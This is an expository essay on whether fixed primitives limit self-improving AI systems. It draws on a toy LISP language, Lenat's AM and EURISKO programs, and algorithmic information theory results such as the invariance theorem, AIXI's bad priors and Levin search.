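# Fixed primitives and learned representations in self-improving AI systems

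## What it means for a system's vocabulary to be fixed

A self-improving AI system is one whose outputs become inputs to its next round of learning. Examples include a theorem prover that proves a lemma and then uses it in later proofs, and a language model that trains on its own best answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers on the subject, covering models that revise a draft, models that train on data they generated, and agents that rewrite their own code. A revised draft is lost when the task ends, while a retrained model or a stored tool carries over. The survey *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) defines a self-improving system as one that helps to modify itself, keeps the modification, and uses the revised version in the next round.

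A system's vocabulary grows when it keeps the concepts it forms. In *Discovery Systems*, which discusses programs such as AM that invented mathematical concepts in the 1970s, Haase (1986) described discovery as a cycle in which the concepts from one round become the terms of the next. Haase called such systems "inquisitive", as opposed to "acquisitive" systems, which search a space whose form never changes. But even an inquisitive system needs some initial terms, and the worry is that these determine what it can ever come up with.

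A primitive is an operation or symbol that a system has from the outset and does not define in terms of others. The psychologists Rule and Piantadosi (2025) use the word in roughly this way in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, and they note that other researchers apply it to any named term, including terms the system built for itself. The stricter sense is more useful for asking about limits because it covers only what the system started with. The base language is the set of primitives plus the rules for combining them. An abstraction is a named, reusable piece built from earlier pieces. For example, in a model of word learning in children that Rule and Piantadosi cite, a learner given the primitives CAUSE, GO and UP can define LIFT(x, y) as CAUSE(x, GO(y, UP)) and then use LIFT as a single word.

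The complaint that a system's vocabulary is fixed could mean any of three things. The system may be unable to state some ideas at any length because they fall outside its expressive span, meaning everything that the base language can state. It may be able to state them, but only with an enormous description length, which is the number of symbols or bits that a statement takes in a given language. Or a statement may exist, possibly quite a short one, but lie beyond the system's reach, meaning that the system will not find it with the search method and computing budget it has.

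### A toy language for lists

A very small programming language is enough to show how these differ. It has eight primitives, most of them borrowed from LISP, which John McCarthy's group developed at MIT in the late 1950s. `nil` is the empty list and `0` is zero. `(+1 n)` adds one to a number. `(cons a x)` puts the item `a` on the front of the list `x`, `(car x)` gives the first item of `x`, and `(cdr x)` gives everything after the first item. `(= a b)` tests whether two values are the same, and `(if p a b)` gives `a` if the test `p` is true and `b` otherwise. Expressions can go inside other expressions, so `(car (cdr x))` gives the second item of a list. A system that used this expression often might define it as a new function called `second`, which would be an abstraction. Functions in this language can take numbers and lists as inputs, but not other functions.

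Suppose that no definition may refer to itself. Then the language has no way to express the length of a list. To see why, take any expression, replace every abstraction in it by the primitives it abbreviates, and let *k* be the number of times `+1` then occurs. Give the expression a list of *k* + 1 zeros. Every number it can produce started out as a 0 and gained at most one for each `+1`, so the answer is at most *k*. The right answer is *k* + 1. No amount of computing time helps with this, and neither does naming more pieces, because the names only abbreviate. (The language can express a length function for lists of up to ten items, or up to a thousand. The expression just keeps growing with the cap.)

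Now let definitions refer to themselves, which programmers call recursion. Length becomes easy:

```
(length x) = (if (= x nil) 0 (+1 (length (cdr x))))
```

The empty list has length 0, and any other list is one longer than what remains after removing its first item. The eight primitives are the same as before and only a rule for combining them has changed, yet the span now includes everything that any computer can compute, given enough time and memory. McCarthy (1960), in *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I*, observed the same about LISP. Combining `car`, `cdr` and `cons` alone gives a limited and rather dull class of functions, and adding conditionals and recursion gives all the computable ones. Arithmetic needs even fewer primitives. In *Recursive Functions of the Integers*, McCarthy started with only "add one" and "equals", then used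 conditionals and recursion to build addition, multiplication, division, a test for primes, and eventually every computable function on the non-negative whole numbers.

So with recursion, span is no longer a problem. Description length still is. Here is one way to sort a list of whole numbers from smallest to largest:

```
(smaller a b m) = (if (= m a) a (if (= m b) b (smaller a b (+1 m))))
(least x)       = (if (= (cdr x) nil) (car x)
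                      (smaller (car x) (least (cdr x)) 0))
(remove a x)    = (if (= a (car x)) (cdr x)
                      (cons (car x) (remove a (cdr x))))
(sort x)        = (if (= x nil) nil
                      (cons (least x) (sort (remove (least x) x))))
```

The language has no "less than", so `smaller` has to count up from zero until it hits one of its two numbers. `least` uses it to find the smallest item in a list, `remove` deletes one copy of an item, and `sort` puts the smallest item first and then sorts the rest. Ignore the brackets and the left-hand sides, and count each name as one symbol. The definition of `sort` takes 13 symbols if the other three functions already have names. A system that has to write all four definitions needs 56. (A cleverer program could save about a dozen.)

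How long would it take to find these programs? Imagine a machine that tries every string of symbols of the right length, a billion a second:

| What the machine looks for | Symbols | Names to choose from | Strings to try | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `length` | 9 | 10 | 10^9 | 1 second |
| `smaller` | 15 | 12 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 178 days |
| `least`, once it has `smaller` | 14 | 11 | 3.8 × 10^14 | 4 days |
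| `remove`, once it has both of those | 14 | 13 | 3.9 × 10^15 | 46 days |
| `sort`, once it has all three | 13 | 13 | 3.0 × 10^14 | 4 days |
| `sort` and its helpers, all at once | 56 | at least 10 | over 10^56 | over 10^39 years |

Finding the four pieces one at a time takes about eight months, while finding them all together takes more than 10^28 times the age of the universe. The final program is the same either way, and it was in the span as soon as the language had recursion. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that builds up its own library of functions. The paper gives the general rule that the difficulty of search is roughly breadth to the power of depth, where breadth is the number of plausible choices at each step and depth is the size of the program. New abstractions make programs shallower but add a few more names to choose from.

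The eight-month figure, however, assumes that something prompts the machine to look for `smaller` and `least` and to keep them once found. If sorting is the only problem anyone sets, the machine is not rewarded for finding the intermediate pieces and is back to 56 symbols. Reach therefore depends on which problems the machine is given and in what order, as well as on the language.

Reach also depends on how the search works, which is why it differs from description length. `smaller` has 15 symbols, with 12 choices for each. If a guide could narrow the choices to the four most promising at every position, without ever discarding the right one, the search would take about one second instead of 178 days, though `smaller` would still be 15 symbols long.

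In *A Basis for a Mathematical Theory of Computation*, McCarthy (1962) wrote that programs that learn to modify their own behaviour need a representation in which the interesting changes to an algorithm are simple. Under this requirement, it is not enough that the representation can express those changes.

### Networks, tokens and training

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which do not start from a list of symbolic operations. A neural network is a very large arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit, or "neuron", in the first layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple fixed step, such as turning negative totals into zero, before passing the result on. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and so on. Training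 usually begins with random weights. Whenever the network's output is wrong, the training procedure nudges the weights in the direction that would have made the error smaller.

A feature is a property of the input that a network has learned to represent in its internal activity. Suppose training gives one neuron positive weights on the left half of a small patch of pixels and negative weights on the right half. That neuron responds strongly when the left half is bright and the right half is dark, so it detects a vertical edge, even though no programmer wrote an edge detector. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes features as patterns that the model learns from its data, with edges and basic shapes in the early layers and faces or objects in the deeper ones. Researchers disagree about what to count as a feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*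 (2026) lists individual neurons, directions in a layer's activity, and nodes in a circuit among the candidates. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) gives a fairly typical definition, in which a feature is a pattern in the input that a particular layer encodes. It has a direction, which can involve many neurons at once, and a strength, which is a single number for how far the pattern is present in a given input.

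Language models take in text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text using a list of tokens that developers normally fix before training. The lists vary between models. *Conceptizer* (2026) gives the example of "carefree" and "carelessness", which are single tokens for the Falcon3 family of models, while other models split each word into "care" and another piece.

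Pretraining is the first and by far the most expensive stage of training. In this stage, a language model is trained to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the features form gradually. The result is called a base model, and the mix of data it was trained on is called the pretraining distribution.

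Post-training is everything developers do to the base model's weights after pretraining. They might train it further on a narrower set of examples, such as radiological images. Or they might use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, is rewarded for good ones and penalized for bad ones, and becomes more likely to produce good ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answers, so a model can work through many problems and learn from its own successful attempts. This makes post-training well suited to self-improvement.

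### Three answers

Does a system's starting vocabulary limit the concepts it can later form, and if so, is the limit one of span, description length or reach? There are three main answers.

One is that learned features remove the limit. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, the psychologist Carey (2014) concedes that a learner who only combines old primitives cannot gain expressive power, but argues that some learning processes create new primitives that the old ones cannot define. For the philosopher Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, neural networks are the clearest case. One of Shea's examples is NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to turn English spelling into pronunciation. Before training, the activity in its middle layer had no useful grouping. After training, that activity fell into separate regions for vowels and consonants,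 a distinction that nobody had built into the layer. Shea's point is that training produced this category from activity that had represented nothing, rather than by combining simpler concepts the network already had, as when LIFT is built from CAUSE, GO and UP.

Another answer is that the pretraining distribution now sets the limits that the old primitives used to set. This view is compatible with everything Shea says about how features form, because it concerns what happens after pretraining. On this view, the base model has the features that helped it predict its data, and each later round of self-improvement selects and recombines those features, because it works on material that the model itself produced. The features therefore limit what the system can learn, as `car` and `cdr` did in the toy language, although they are far more numerous and no one wrote them by hand. Pretraining data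 does affect how easily a model learns things later. *Nothing from Something* (2026) reports that small language models learned the number zero faster if they had first trained on ordinary language. The claim that pretraining fixes a new vocabulary is stronger, because it concerns what a model can ever learn as well as how quickly.

The remaining answer is that systems have always been limited by their reach, meaning what they can express in practice, rather than their span, meaning what they can express in principle. Rule and Piantadosi defend a version of this answer for human beings. They are responding to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that learning can never increase what a mind is able to express, much as no program written in Python lets Python compute something it could not compute before. They reply that people probably have no expressive power left to gain, since a mind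 that can already represent any computation has nothing to add. But people have limited memory and time, so learning a new combination of old concepts can make a very large difference to what they can think in practice. The toy language with recursion is a small example of the same thing in machines. It could express `sort` from the beginning, and whether finding it took eight months or 10^39 years depended entirely on which pieces already had names.

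## How AM and EURISKO built concepts from LISP

AM was a program that invented mathematical concepts, starting from elementary set theory and with no problem to solve. Doug Lenat wrote it at Stanford. *AM* (Lenat, 1976) includes the program's starting concepts, the rules it followed, and a task-by-task trace of its best run, so readers can check the common complaint that AM's starting vocabulary held it back.

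### The machinery

AM began with 115 concepts, such as sets, lists, union, deletion and equality. None of them concerned numbers. Each concept was a frame, a record with about 25 labelled slots for its definition, known examples, generalizations and so on. Most slots started empty. One slot held the concept's "worth", a number from 0 to 1000. The definitions and algorithms were pieces of LISP that the program could run and, in simple ways, edit. AM also worked with bags, which are collections that ignore order, like sets, but keep repeats, like lists.

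AM worked entirely by filling in slots, using about 250 heuristics, which were if-then rules of thumb that Lenat wrote by hand. A heuristic could add a task to the agenda, create a new concept, or change an entry in a slot. For example, if a predicate (a test with a yes-or-no answer) almost never came out true, one heuristic added the task of finding a looser version of it. Other heuristics made new operations from old ones by composing two of them, running one backwards, restricting one to a narrower class of inputs, or giving one the same input twice (which turns multiplication into squaring).

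The agenda was a list of tasks, each with one or more reasons attached. A reason was an English phrase that AM could not analyse, plus a rating R. The program combined the ratings like this:

```
priority = min(1, √(sum of R²) / 1000) × (0.2 A + 0.3 S + 0.5 C)
```

Here A, S and C are the worths of the type of action, the slot and the concept. For example, the task of checking examples of prime numbers has four reasons, rated 200, 300, 200 and 500, which make the first factor 0.648. A, S and C are 100, 700 and 800, so the second factor is 630 and the priority is 408. AM then carried out the task with the highest priority, and that priority also determined how much time and memory the task could use. Lenat called the formula an ad hoc guess and kept it because it worked.

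### From equality to Goldbach's conjecture

The route to numbers began with a failure. In the 41st task of the best run, AM looked for examples of equality by testing random pairs of objects. It got 151 failures and 2 successes, so the heuristic about rarely true predicates applied, and the next task was to loosen the definition of equality. In simplified form, that definition and one of the results were:

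```
(equal x y)     = if x or y is not a non-empty list: (= x y)
                  otherwise: (equal (car x) (car y))
                             and (equal (cdr x) (cdr y))

(same-size x y) = if x or y is not a non-empty list: (= x y)
                  otherwise: (same-size (cdr x) (cdr y))
```

Two lists are equal if their first items are equal and the rest of the lists are equal. AM deleted the condition on first items. The remaining definition only checked whether the lists ended at the same point, so it tested for equal length. Lenat, watching the run, renamed it "Same-size". Deleting the other condition instead gave a second, less useful predicate, and replacing "and" with "or" gave a third that Lenat described as bizarre.

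Then came an operation called CANONIZE. It takes two predicates, one looser than the other, and searches for a function f such that

```
loose(x, y)  is true exactly when  strict(f(x), f(y))  is true.
```

For Same-size and equality, f has to turn any two lists of the same length into identical objects. AM found a function that turns a list into a bag and replaces every item with the symbol T, so (a b c) and (x y z) both become (T T T). AM made a new concept out of all the possible bags of Ts, and Lenat renamed it "Numbers". Three is (T T T) and zero is the empty bag.

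Arithmetic followed from restricting the old bag operations to these new objects. Taking one bag away from another became subtraction. Multiplication came from an operation that makes a copy of one bag for each item in another, then joins the copies. Given (T T T) and (T T), it produces six Ts.

AM next ran multiplication backwards. For 12, this gives every bag of numbers greater than 1 whose product is 12: (12), (2 6), (3 4) and (2 2 3). Pooling their contents gives all the divisors of 12 except 1. Another heuristic was to define a new concept for the inputs that give an operation extreme outputs. Very small sets counted as extreme, so AM defined the numbers with no divisors, with one, with two and with three. It found no numbers without divisors and only the number 1 with a single divisor. The numbers with two divisors were the primes, and those with three were all perfect squares.

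Finally, AM ran addition backwards to get all the ways of writing a number as a sum. It restricted this operation to even inputs, kept only the sums made entirely of primes, and found at least one such sum for every number it tried. Lenat named this result "Goldbach's conjecture".

### How much of this was AM's doing

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of *two* primes, but the trace defines backwards addition as giving bags of any size. On that definition the result is trivial, because every even number is a sum of 2s. (A footnote about a later task mentions two primes, so the program may have done something narrower than the trace describes.) Addition has a similar problem. The trace derives it by restricting the union of bags to numbers, but the thesis's appendix defines that union so that each item appears as many times as it does in whichever bag has more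 of it. The union of (T T) and (T) is then (T T), which is the larger of the two numbers, not their sum.

Mismatches like these help explain why Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna's *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* criticized AM's methods as obscure, however impressive its results. Haase, who rebuilt much of AM at MIT, called their criticisms careful and well thought out, though perhaps of the kind theorists make of experimentalists. Haase's account of Goldbach's conjecture differs from the trace. He has AM adding primes together and finding that the sums are exactly the even numbers, which cannot be right, since 2 + 3 = 5.

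Lenat also contributed during the run. The thesis states that AM received no help from the user, but this seems to mean help with choosing tasks. When AM's methods for computing square roots, factorizations and divisors proved too slow, it prompted the user for better algorithms and received them. One listed reason for applying CANONIZE to Same-size was that the user had just renamed Same-size. Lenat was also aware of the subtler problem that heuristics written by someone who knows number theory may encode a path to it.

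There is also evidence on the other side. When Lenat added geometrical concepts such as points, lines, angles and triangles, without adding any heuristics, AM produced the concepts of congruent and similar triangles. This would be surprising if the heuristics were just number theory in disguise. AM also arrived at multiplication in four separate ways and defined numbers with unusually many divisors, an idea that was new to Lenat, although Ramanujan had published it in 1915.

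In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, a later reply to critics, Lenat and John Seely Brown credited LISP with much of AM's success. This also changed the explanation of AM's failure.

### Why AM stopped

A typical run of AM took about an hour of processor time and 200 tasks. By the end it had about 300 concepts, and Lenat estimated that 25 of the new ones were winners, 100 were acceptable and 60 were losers. One of the losers tested whether two things were equal and then inserted the answer, "true" or "false", into a third. Runs ended because the computer ran out of memory, but the quality of AM's work was already falling by then.

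In the thesis, Lenat blamed missing heuristics. The starting concepts came with rules written for them, but the concepts AM made itself had almost none. As AM moved further from its starting point, it had to rely more on very general rules, such as rules about objects of any kind when it was working on numbers. AM also could not write better rules, because the "if" part of a heuristic could contain any LISP test and so had no regular structure for the program to work on. Lenat suspected that about ten of the right rules about rules would fix this.

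EURISKO, AM's successor, was meant to discover heuristics as well as mathematics. In *EURISKO*, the paper on its design, Lenat gave a new account of how AM had worked. On this account, AM made small edits to LISP code, and the edits worked because LISP is so closely related to mathematics. For example, deleting half of the definition of equality left a test for equal length rather than nonsense. When Lenat's program applied the same sorts of edits to useful heuristics, the results were almost always useless, and often worse than useless.

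For example, if an edit removed the condition "almost never came out true" from the heuristic that loosened equality, the rule would still run. But it would add tasks to loosen every predicate that AM had tested at length, filling the agenda with pointless work.

Haase calls a representation "tight" when small changes to its syntax usually produce something meaningful. A search that moves by small edits needs this property as well as short programs. A useful heuristic might take only a few lines of LISP and still be hard to reach by editing, because nearly all the programs one edit away from it are meaningless.

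Haase accepted this account but thought it incomplete. An inquisitive system keeps adding to its vocabulary, so starting with a tight representation is not enough. The procedure that makes new concepts must also keep the representation tight and be able to take its own products as inputs, or it will stop after one round.

Some of AM's heuristics met this requirement. One applied when some but not most members of one class also belonged to another. It defined the overlap as a new class, which could then overlap with others. CANONIZE did not meet the requirement. Haase points out that AM used CANONIZE successfully only once, to get from bags to numbers, and argues that it could never have worked a second time. Mathematically, Same-size sorts lists into groups by length, such as lists with no items and lists with one. A general procedure would have detected that a predicate was sorting objects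 into groups and then made the groups into concepts. CANONIZE detected only a handful of groupings, which came from simple changes to lists such as reordering, adding or replacing items. Its output was a bag of identical Ts, which had no such structure left for it to detect.

AM had numbers to work with, but its one procedure for turning a similarity into a new type of object did not apply to them. A second use of the procedure there would have been valuable. Grouping numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 5, and treating each group as a single object, gives modular arithmetic.

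### Two attempts to fix it

EURISKO used a new language for heuristics, in which each heuristic was a frame with dozens of slots rather than a single block of LISP code. The slots included a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant, a slower test of whether it was, various types of action, and descriptive properties. An edit could now change one meaningful part and leave the others alone. Lenat reports that small edits then usually gave meaningful variants, as they had in mathematics.

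Each *type* of slot also had its own frame. The frame for the slot "IsA", for example, recorded that its inverse was "Examples", so that adding an entry to one added an entry to the other. Because slots were concepts like any others, EURISKO could define new types of slot and so extend the language in which it wrote its heuristics. A heuristic could refer to a slot in the same way whether the program stored the slot's value or computed it from other slots, and a slot could change from one to the other over time. The choice of primitives at this level could therefore change, although everything still ran on LISP.

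Lenat reports that EURISKO found powerful new concepts, designs and heuristics in eight areas, including naval fleet design, chip design and the search for heuristics and slots. But people had supplied much of the fit between syntax and meaning, which Lenat writes came about partly by design and partly by evolution. EURISKO's control procedures were also frames so that the program could rewrite them, but whenever it did, it introduced bugs.

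A better language does not remove limits that come from the data. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) added two steps to AM's model of discovery: making new heuristics from time to time and, more rarely, changing the representation. The same paper gives the example of a program that learns physics from a simulator built on Newton's laws. The program might find an elegant reformulation of Newtonian mechanics, but it could never discover relativity, because the simulator contains no relativistic effects.

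Haase built the requirement about reusable concepts into the design of a program called Cyrano, whereas EURISKO relied on heuristics that improved other heuristics. All of Cyrano's concepts were types in a single network, ordered from general to specific, and every new concept became another type. In place of CANONIZE, Cyrano had a procedure that took any relation and mapped each object to the class of all objects related to it by that relation. Given Same-size, the procedure mapped a list of five items to the class of all five-item lists. That class was an ordinary concept, so Cyrano could apply the procedure to such classes too. Operations on objects also carried over to their classes, so joining two lists became addition.

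It is hard to say how well this worked. Haase says that an early prototype, which stayed close to EURISKO's design, reproduced about half of AM's reported results. In the later paper, Haase expects the new version to produce modular arithmetic and vectors once it has made enough progress, and admits that Cyrano had not got far enough to show how to choose among the many classes it could form. So Haase convincingly explains why CANONIZE worked only once, but does not demonstrate that fixing it would have kept AM going.

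### Did the primitives cap AM?

AM's definitions were LISP programs, and LISP can express any computable function. However, AM could write only the programs it could reach through its own edits and combining operations. These included composing operations, repeating them along a list and running them backwards, which closely resemble the composition, recursion and open-ended search from which logicians build all the computable functions. Lenat did not prove that AM's versions were enough, so AM could have stopped because it had used up what its 115 starting concepts could express, but none of the diagnoses above identifies a concept that AM missed because it was impossible to state.

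AM's main discoveries had short descriptions. Haase counted one syntactic step from AM's starting point to multiplication and five to Divisors-Of. The trace also shows that multiplication took a single application of an operation AM had from the outset. Even so, AM didn't reach multiplication until its 57th task, or divisors until its 144th.

Haase remarks that an exhaustive search would eventually have found both, but it could have taken a long time. If a program only composed pairs of concepts, and any two could be composed, 115 concepts would yield 13,225 compositions in the first round and about 178 million in the second. In Haase's view, numbers and primes focused the search on a few of these possibilities that were worth pursuing.

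Lenat's experiments show how much depended on the search:

| What Lenat changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Gave every starting concept the same worth | The same major discoveries, about three times slower |
| Picked each task at random from the top 20 | Major discoveries about three times slower |
| Kept every task, picked at random from all of them, and started with equal worths | Slower by a factor of 100 or more |
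| Added the Cartesian product of two sets (all pairs with one item from each) | Multiplication appeared first as a special case of it |
| Removed equality | No numbers at all |

The last row is the best evidence that the starting concepts mattered. Lenat reports that without equality, AM spent its time on dull variations on sets and lists and never found equality or numbers. LISP could still express both, so removing equality left AM's span unchanged. It reduced AM's reach by removing the short path from a rarely true predicate to a looser one and then to CANONIZE.

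The starting concepts did limit AM, though not in the way the complaint supposes. The procedures that made new concepts probably limited it more, since they stayed the same while the concepts multiplied. Lenat suspected that a gap like the missing equality would "heal over" if the program ran long enough. The experiment could not settle this, because AM had only about an hour of processor time and a couple of hundred new concepts in which to find another route.

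## What the invariance theorem says about the choice of primitives

AM lost the whole of arithmetic when equality was removed, although LISP could still express it. Algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin founded independently in the 1960s, measures this kind of dependence on primitives in bits. The choice of primitives still matters for a system that has to search for its programs, even though the theory's invariance theorem seems to show that it hardly does.

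### The theorem and its proof

A universal machine is a computer, or a programming language, that can imitate every other. Let U be one whose programs are strings of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on U is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x:

```
K_U(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }
```

A string of a thousand 9s has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A thousand digits from a fair ten-sided die almost certainly have high complexity, since the shortest program that prints them is roughly a print command followed by the digits themselves. Because a string can encode a function, a picture or a physical theory, `K_U(x)` is a general measure of description length relative to the reference machine U.

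Now take a second machine, V. The invariance theorem states that there is a constant c such that, for every x,

```
K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c
```

The proof constructs a program for x on U by putting an interpreter for V in front of the shortest program for x on V. Bédard (2025) counts the added bits in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*. If it takes n bits to specify V to U, the new program consists of n ones, a zero, those n bits, and the unchanged program for V, in that order. The ones and the zero mark where the description of V ends. The new program is 2n + 1 bits longer than the one on V, so c = 2n + 1.

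The constant doesn't depend on x because the header is the same for every x. If V can also imitate U with a fixed header, the two complexities differ by at most a fixed amount for any x. Bédard gives LISP and Python as an example.

The proof requires U to accept V's programs unchanged, and not every universal machine can. Bédard mentions one that accepts the program it imitates only as a row of ones, whose number encodes the program. A 20-bit program then becomes a row of more than a million ones. This machine can compute everything U can, so its expressive span is complete, but no constant bounds the difference in program length.

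### How large the constant can be

In the toy language for lists, `sort` took 56 symbols from scratch and 13 once `smaller`, `least` and `remove` had names. Let U be the language without those names and V the language with them. The interpreter consists of the three definitions, which take 43 symbols, so the constant is more than three times as long as the program it is added to. For a program of 10,000 symbols, the same constant would add less than 0.5% to the length.

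Kolmogorov had long strings in mind. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, quote his view that reasonable languages would agree to within "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", which makes the complexity of *War and Peace* fairly well defined. But most concepts that a discovery program looks for are only a few lines long, and a few hundred bits may be more than the whole definition. As Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy*, c can also be arbitrarily large, and the theorem doesn't give a string length beyond which c stops mattering.

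In fact, for any string there is a universal machine on which that string is as simple as possible. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, takes a string s of a million coin tosses and an ordinary universal machine, U_nice, and defines another:

```
U_bad(0)  = s
U_bad(1y) = U_nice(y)
```

On U_bad, s has a one-bit program. Every other string needs a program one bit longer than on U_nice, so U_bad is still universal. The constant is 1 bit for translating programs from U_nice to U_bad and about a million bits for the reverse, because an interpreter for U_bad has to contain s.

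No engineer would build U_bad. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call such cases a philosophical nuisance, comparable to wiring a long number into a computer's hardware. They suggest counting a machine as natural if it has a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. But they admit that there is no agreed reference machine, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular.

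Müller tried to avoid this circularity. U_bad needs one bit to imitate U_nice, while U_nice needs about a million to imitate U_bad, so perhaps unnatural machines are the ones that are hard to imitate. Müller made this precise by defining a random walk over all universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads one random bit. It then treats the rest of its input as some other machine would, and the walk moves to that machine if it is universal. For example, reading a 1 moves the walk from U_bad to U_nice. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that one. If the share of time the walk spent at each machine converged, it would measure how natural that machine was, without anyone having to pick a reference machine.

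The walk has no stable shares of time to read off, because it can climb forever through a series of universal machines that Müller constructed. In this series M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, Mᵢ reads i bits, goes back to an ordinary machine if they are all zeros, and otherwise turns into Mᵢ₊₁. The chances of moving up are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and their product is about 0.29, so a walk that reaches M₁ has at least about a 29% chance of climbing forever.

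Some smaller sets of machines do have stable shares. But scrambling the outputs of all the machines in such a set by one fixed, reversible rule gives a new set with equally good mathematical properties, in which different strings are simple. Müller argues that any other method would fail for the same reason, because scrambling the strings amounts to renaming the things they stand for. If that is right, mathematics alone cannot pick out the best primitives, and some judgement about which things should be simple has to come from outside it.

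### Predictors recover from a bad machine, but agents may not

Solomonoff's method of prediction treats every program as a hypothesis about where a sequence comes from. A program of length L starts with weight 2^−L, so shorter programs count for more. The method discards programs that contradict the data, then predicts the next symbol to which the remaining programs give the most total weight.

Suppose a program of K bits generates the sequence. Each time the predictor is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was on the wrong symbol, and the predictor discards that weight. The total weight starts at 1 or less and never falls below 2^−K, because the true program is never discarded. It can therefore halve at most K times, so the predictor makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence. With a different reference machine, the limit is K + c. In this sense, according to *Nonparametric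 General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), prediction works for any choice of machine.

A limit of K + c mistakes is still no help on a sequence shorter than K + c. Rathmanner and Hutter note that for any short sequence and any continuation, some choice of machine makes that continuation the most probable. They propose putting earlier knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, before the sequence so that the predictor never works from a short one. The choice of machine then matters less, but the predictions depend on which earlier data someone chose to include.

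Agents can do much worse with a badly chosen reference machine. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter that no real computer could run, gives every computable environment a weight in the same way and picks the actions with the highest expected future reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that AIXI can have no invariance theorem. For any computable policy, however poor, there is a reference machine that gives most of the weight to environments that behave normally while the agent follows the policy but give zero reward forever once it deviates. While AIXI follows the policy, these environments look the same as the normal ones, so no observation counts against them. AIXI will deviate only if it expects almost no reward from following the policy.

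Leike gives the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the policy gets only every third bit right, it earns a third of the maximum, and AIXI follows it forever, although tossing a coin would earn half. The same agent predicts well if it maximizes only its next reward, because then a threat about later rewards has no effect.

The machine that causes this can have a short interpreter. Suppose AIXI deviates from the policy only when it expects less than 1% of the maximum reward. By Leike's figures, the bad machine then needs seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The ordinary machine can run the bad machine's programs with a fixed overhead plus the bits needed to describe the policy and the 1% threshold. This total is small if the policy is simple. A short interpreter therefore guarantees very little for agents, even if everyone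 could agree on a reference machine.

A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of what it did. Adding exploration helps. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks one environment at random according to the current weights, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then picks again. Leike proves that the expected value of this policy approaches the optimum in the long run, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends the same remedy. But if some mistakes are irreversible, an agent that tries everything will eventually make one.

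Self-improving systems that choose their own problems, as AM did with its agenda, are probably closer to AIXI than to Solomonoff's predictor. A system that avoids problems its vocabulary handles badly won't collect the evidence that would lead it to change that vocabulary.

### What a constant costs in search

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, and no program can compute it for every string. Leonid Levin's variant adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. Rathmanner and Hutter give the definition, which is computable:

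```
Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ time(p) : U(p) = x }
```

In round t, Levin search runs every program of length L ≤ t for 2^(t−L) steps, so a program that is one bit longer gets half as much time. If no program is the beginning of another, round t takes at most 2^t steps in total.

For example, take a 20-bit program that needs 1,024 (2^10) steps to solve a problem. It finishes in round 30. All the rounds up to that point take at most about 2^31 steps, which is two seconds on a machine that performs a billion steps a second. Now suppose that the system starts with a worse language, in which the shortest solution is c bits longer. Each extra bit delays the solution by one round, and each round can take twice as long as the one before, so the cost goes up by a factor of 2^c:

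| Extra bits (c) | Factor (2^c) | Time to find the program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 37 minutes |
| 20 | about 1 million | 26 days |
| 40 | about 1.1 × 10^12 | 75,000 years |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 9 × 10^22 years |

An interpreter may also slow programs down. If it makes them eight times slower, that costs three more rounds. (The true penalty can be smaller than c bits, since U may have a better program than an interpreter followed by V's program.)

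Kolmogorov's "hundreds of bits" would fall below the last row of the table. Choosing between two universal languages of the kind the theorem covers does not affect span, and it changes description length by at most a fixed amount. But the effect on reach grows exponentially with the difference in description length.

### Paying for the interpreter once

A system that learns vocabulary changes its own reference machine. Once the toy system has stored `smaller`, `least` and `remove`, it writes its programs for V instead of U, and the 43 symbols of definitions are already in memory. Bédard proves a chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity that fits this case. The complexity of two things together is the complexity of the first plus the complexity of the second given the first, up to a small logarithmic term. If the first is a library of definitions, the total includes its complexity only once, however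 many solutions use it.

The savings in search depend on when the system gets the library. Suppose there are 20 problems, and that the solution to each takes 60 bits, of which 40 are the same definitions every time. Ignore running time, and let an n-bit search take 2^n steps at a billion steps a second:

| How the system gets the definitions | Total search time |
|---|---|
| It never stores them and solves each problem from scratch | 730 years |
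| It extracts them from its first solution | 37 years |
| It finds them first, as the answer to an easier problem | 18 minutes |

Storing the definitions saves a factor of 20, because there are 20 problems. Splitting a 60-bit search into a 40-bit search and some 20-bit ones saves much more, but it requires an easier problem to come first, as with `sort`. A system that only compresses the solutions it already has must still run the full 60-bit search to find the first one.

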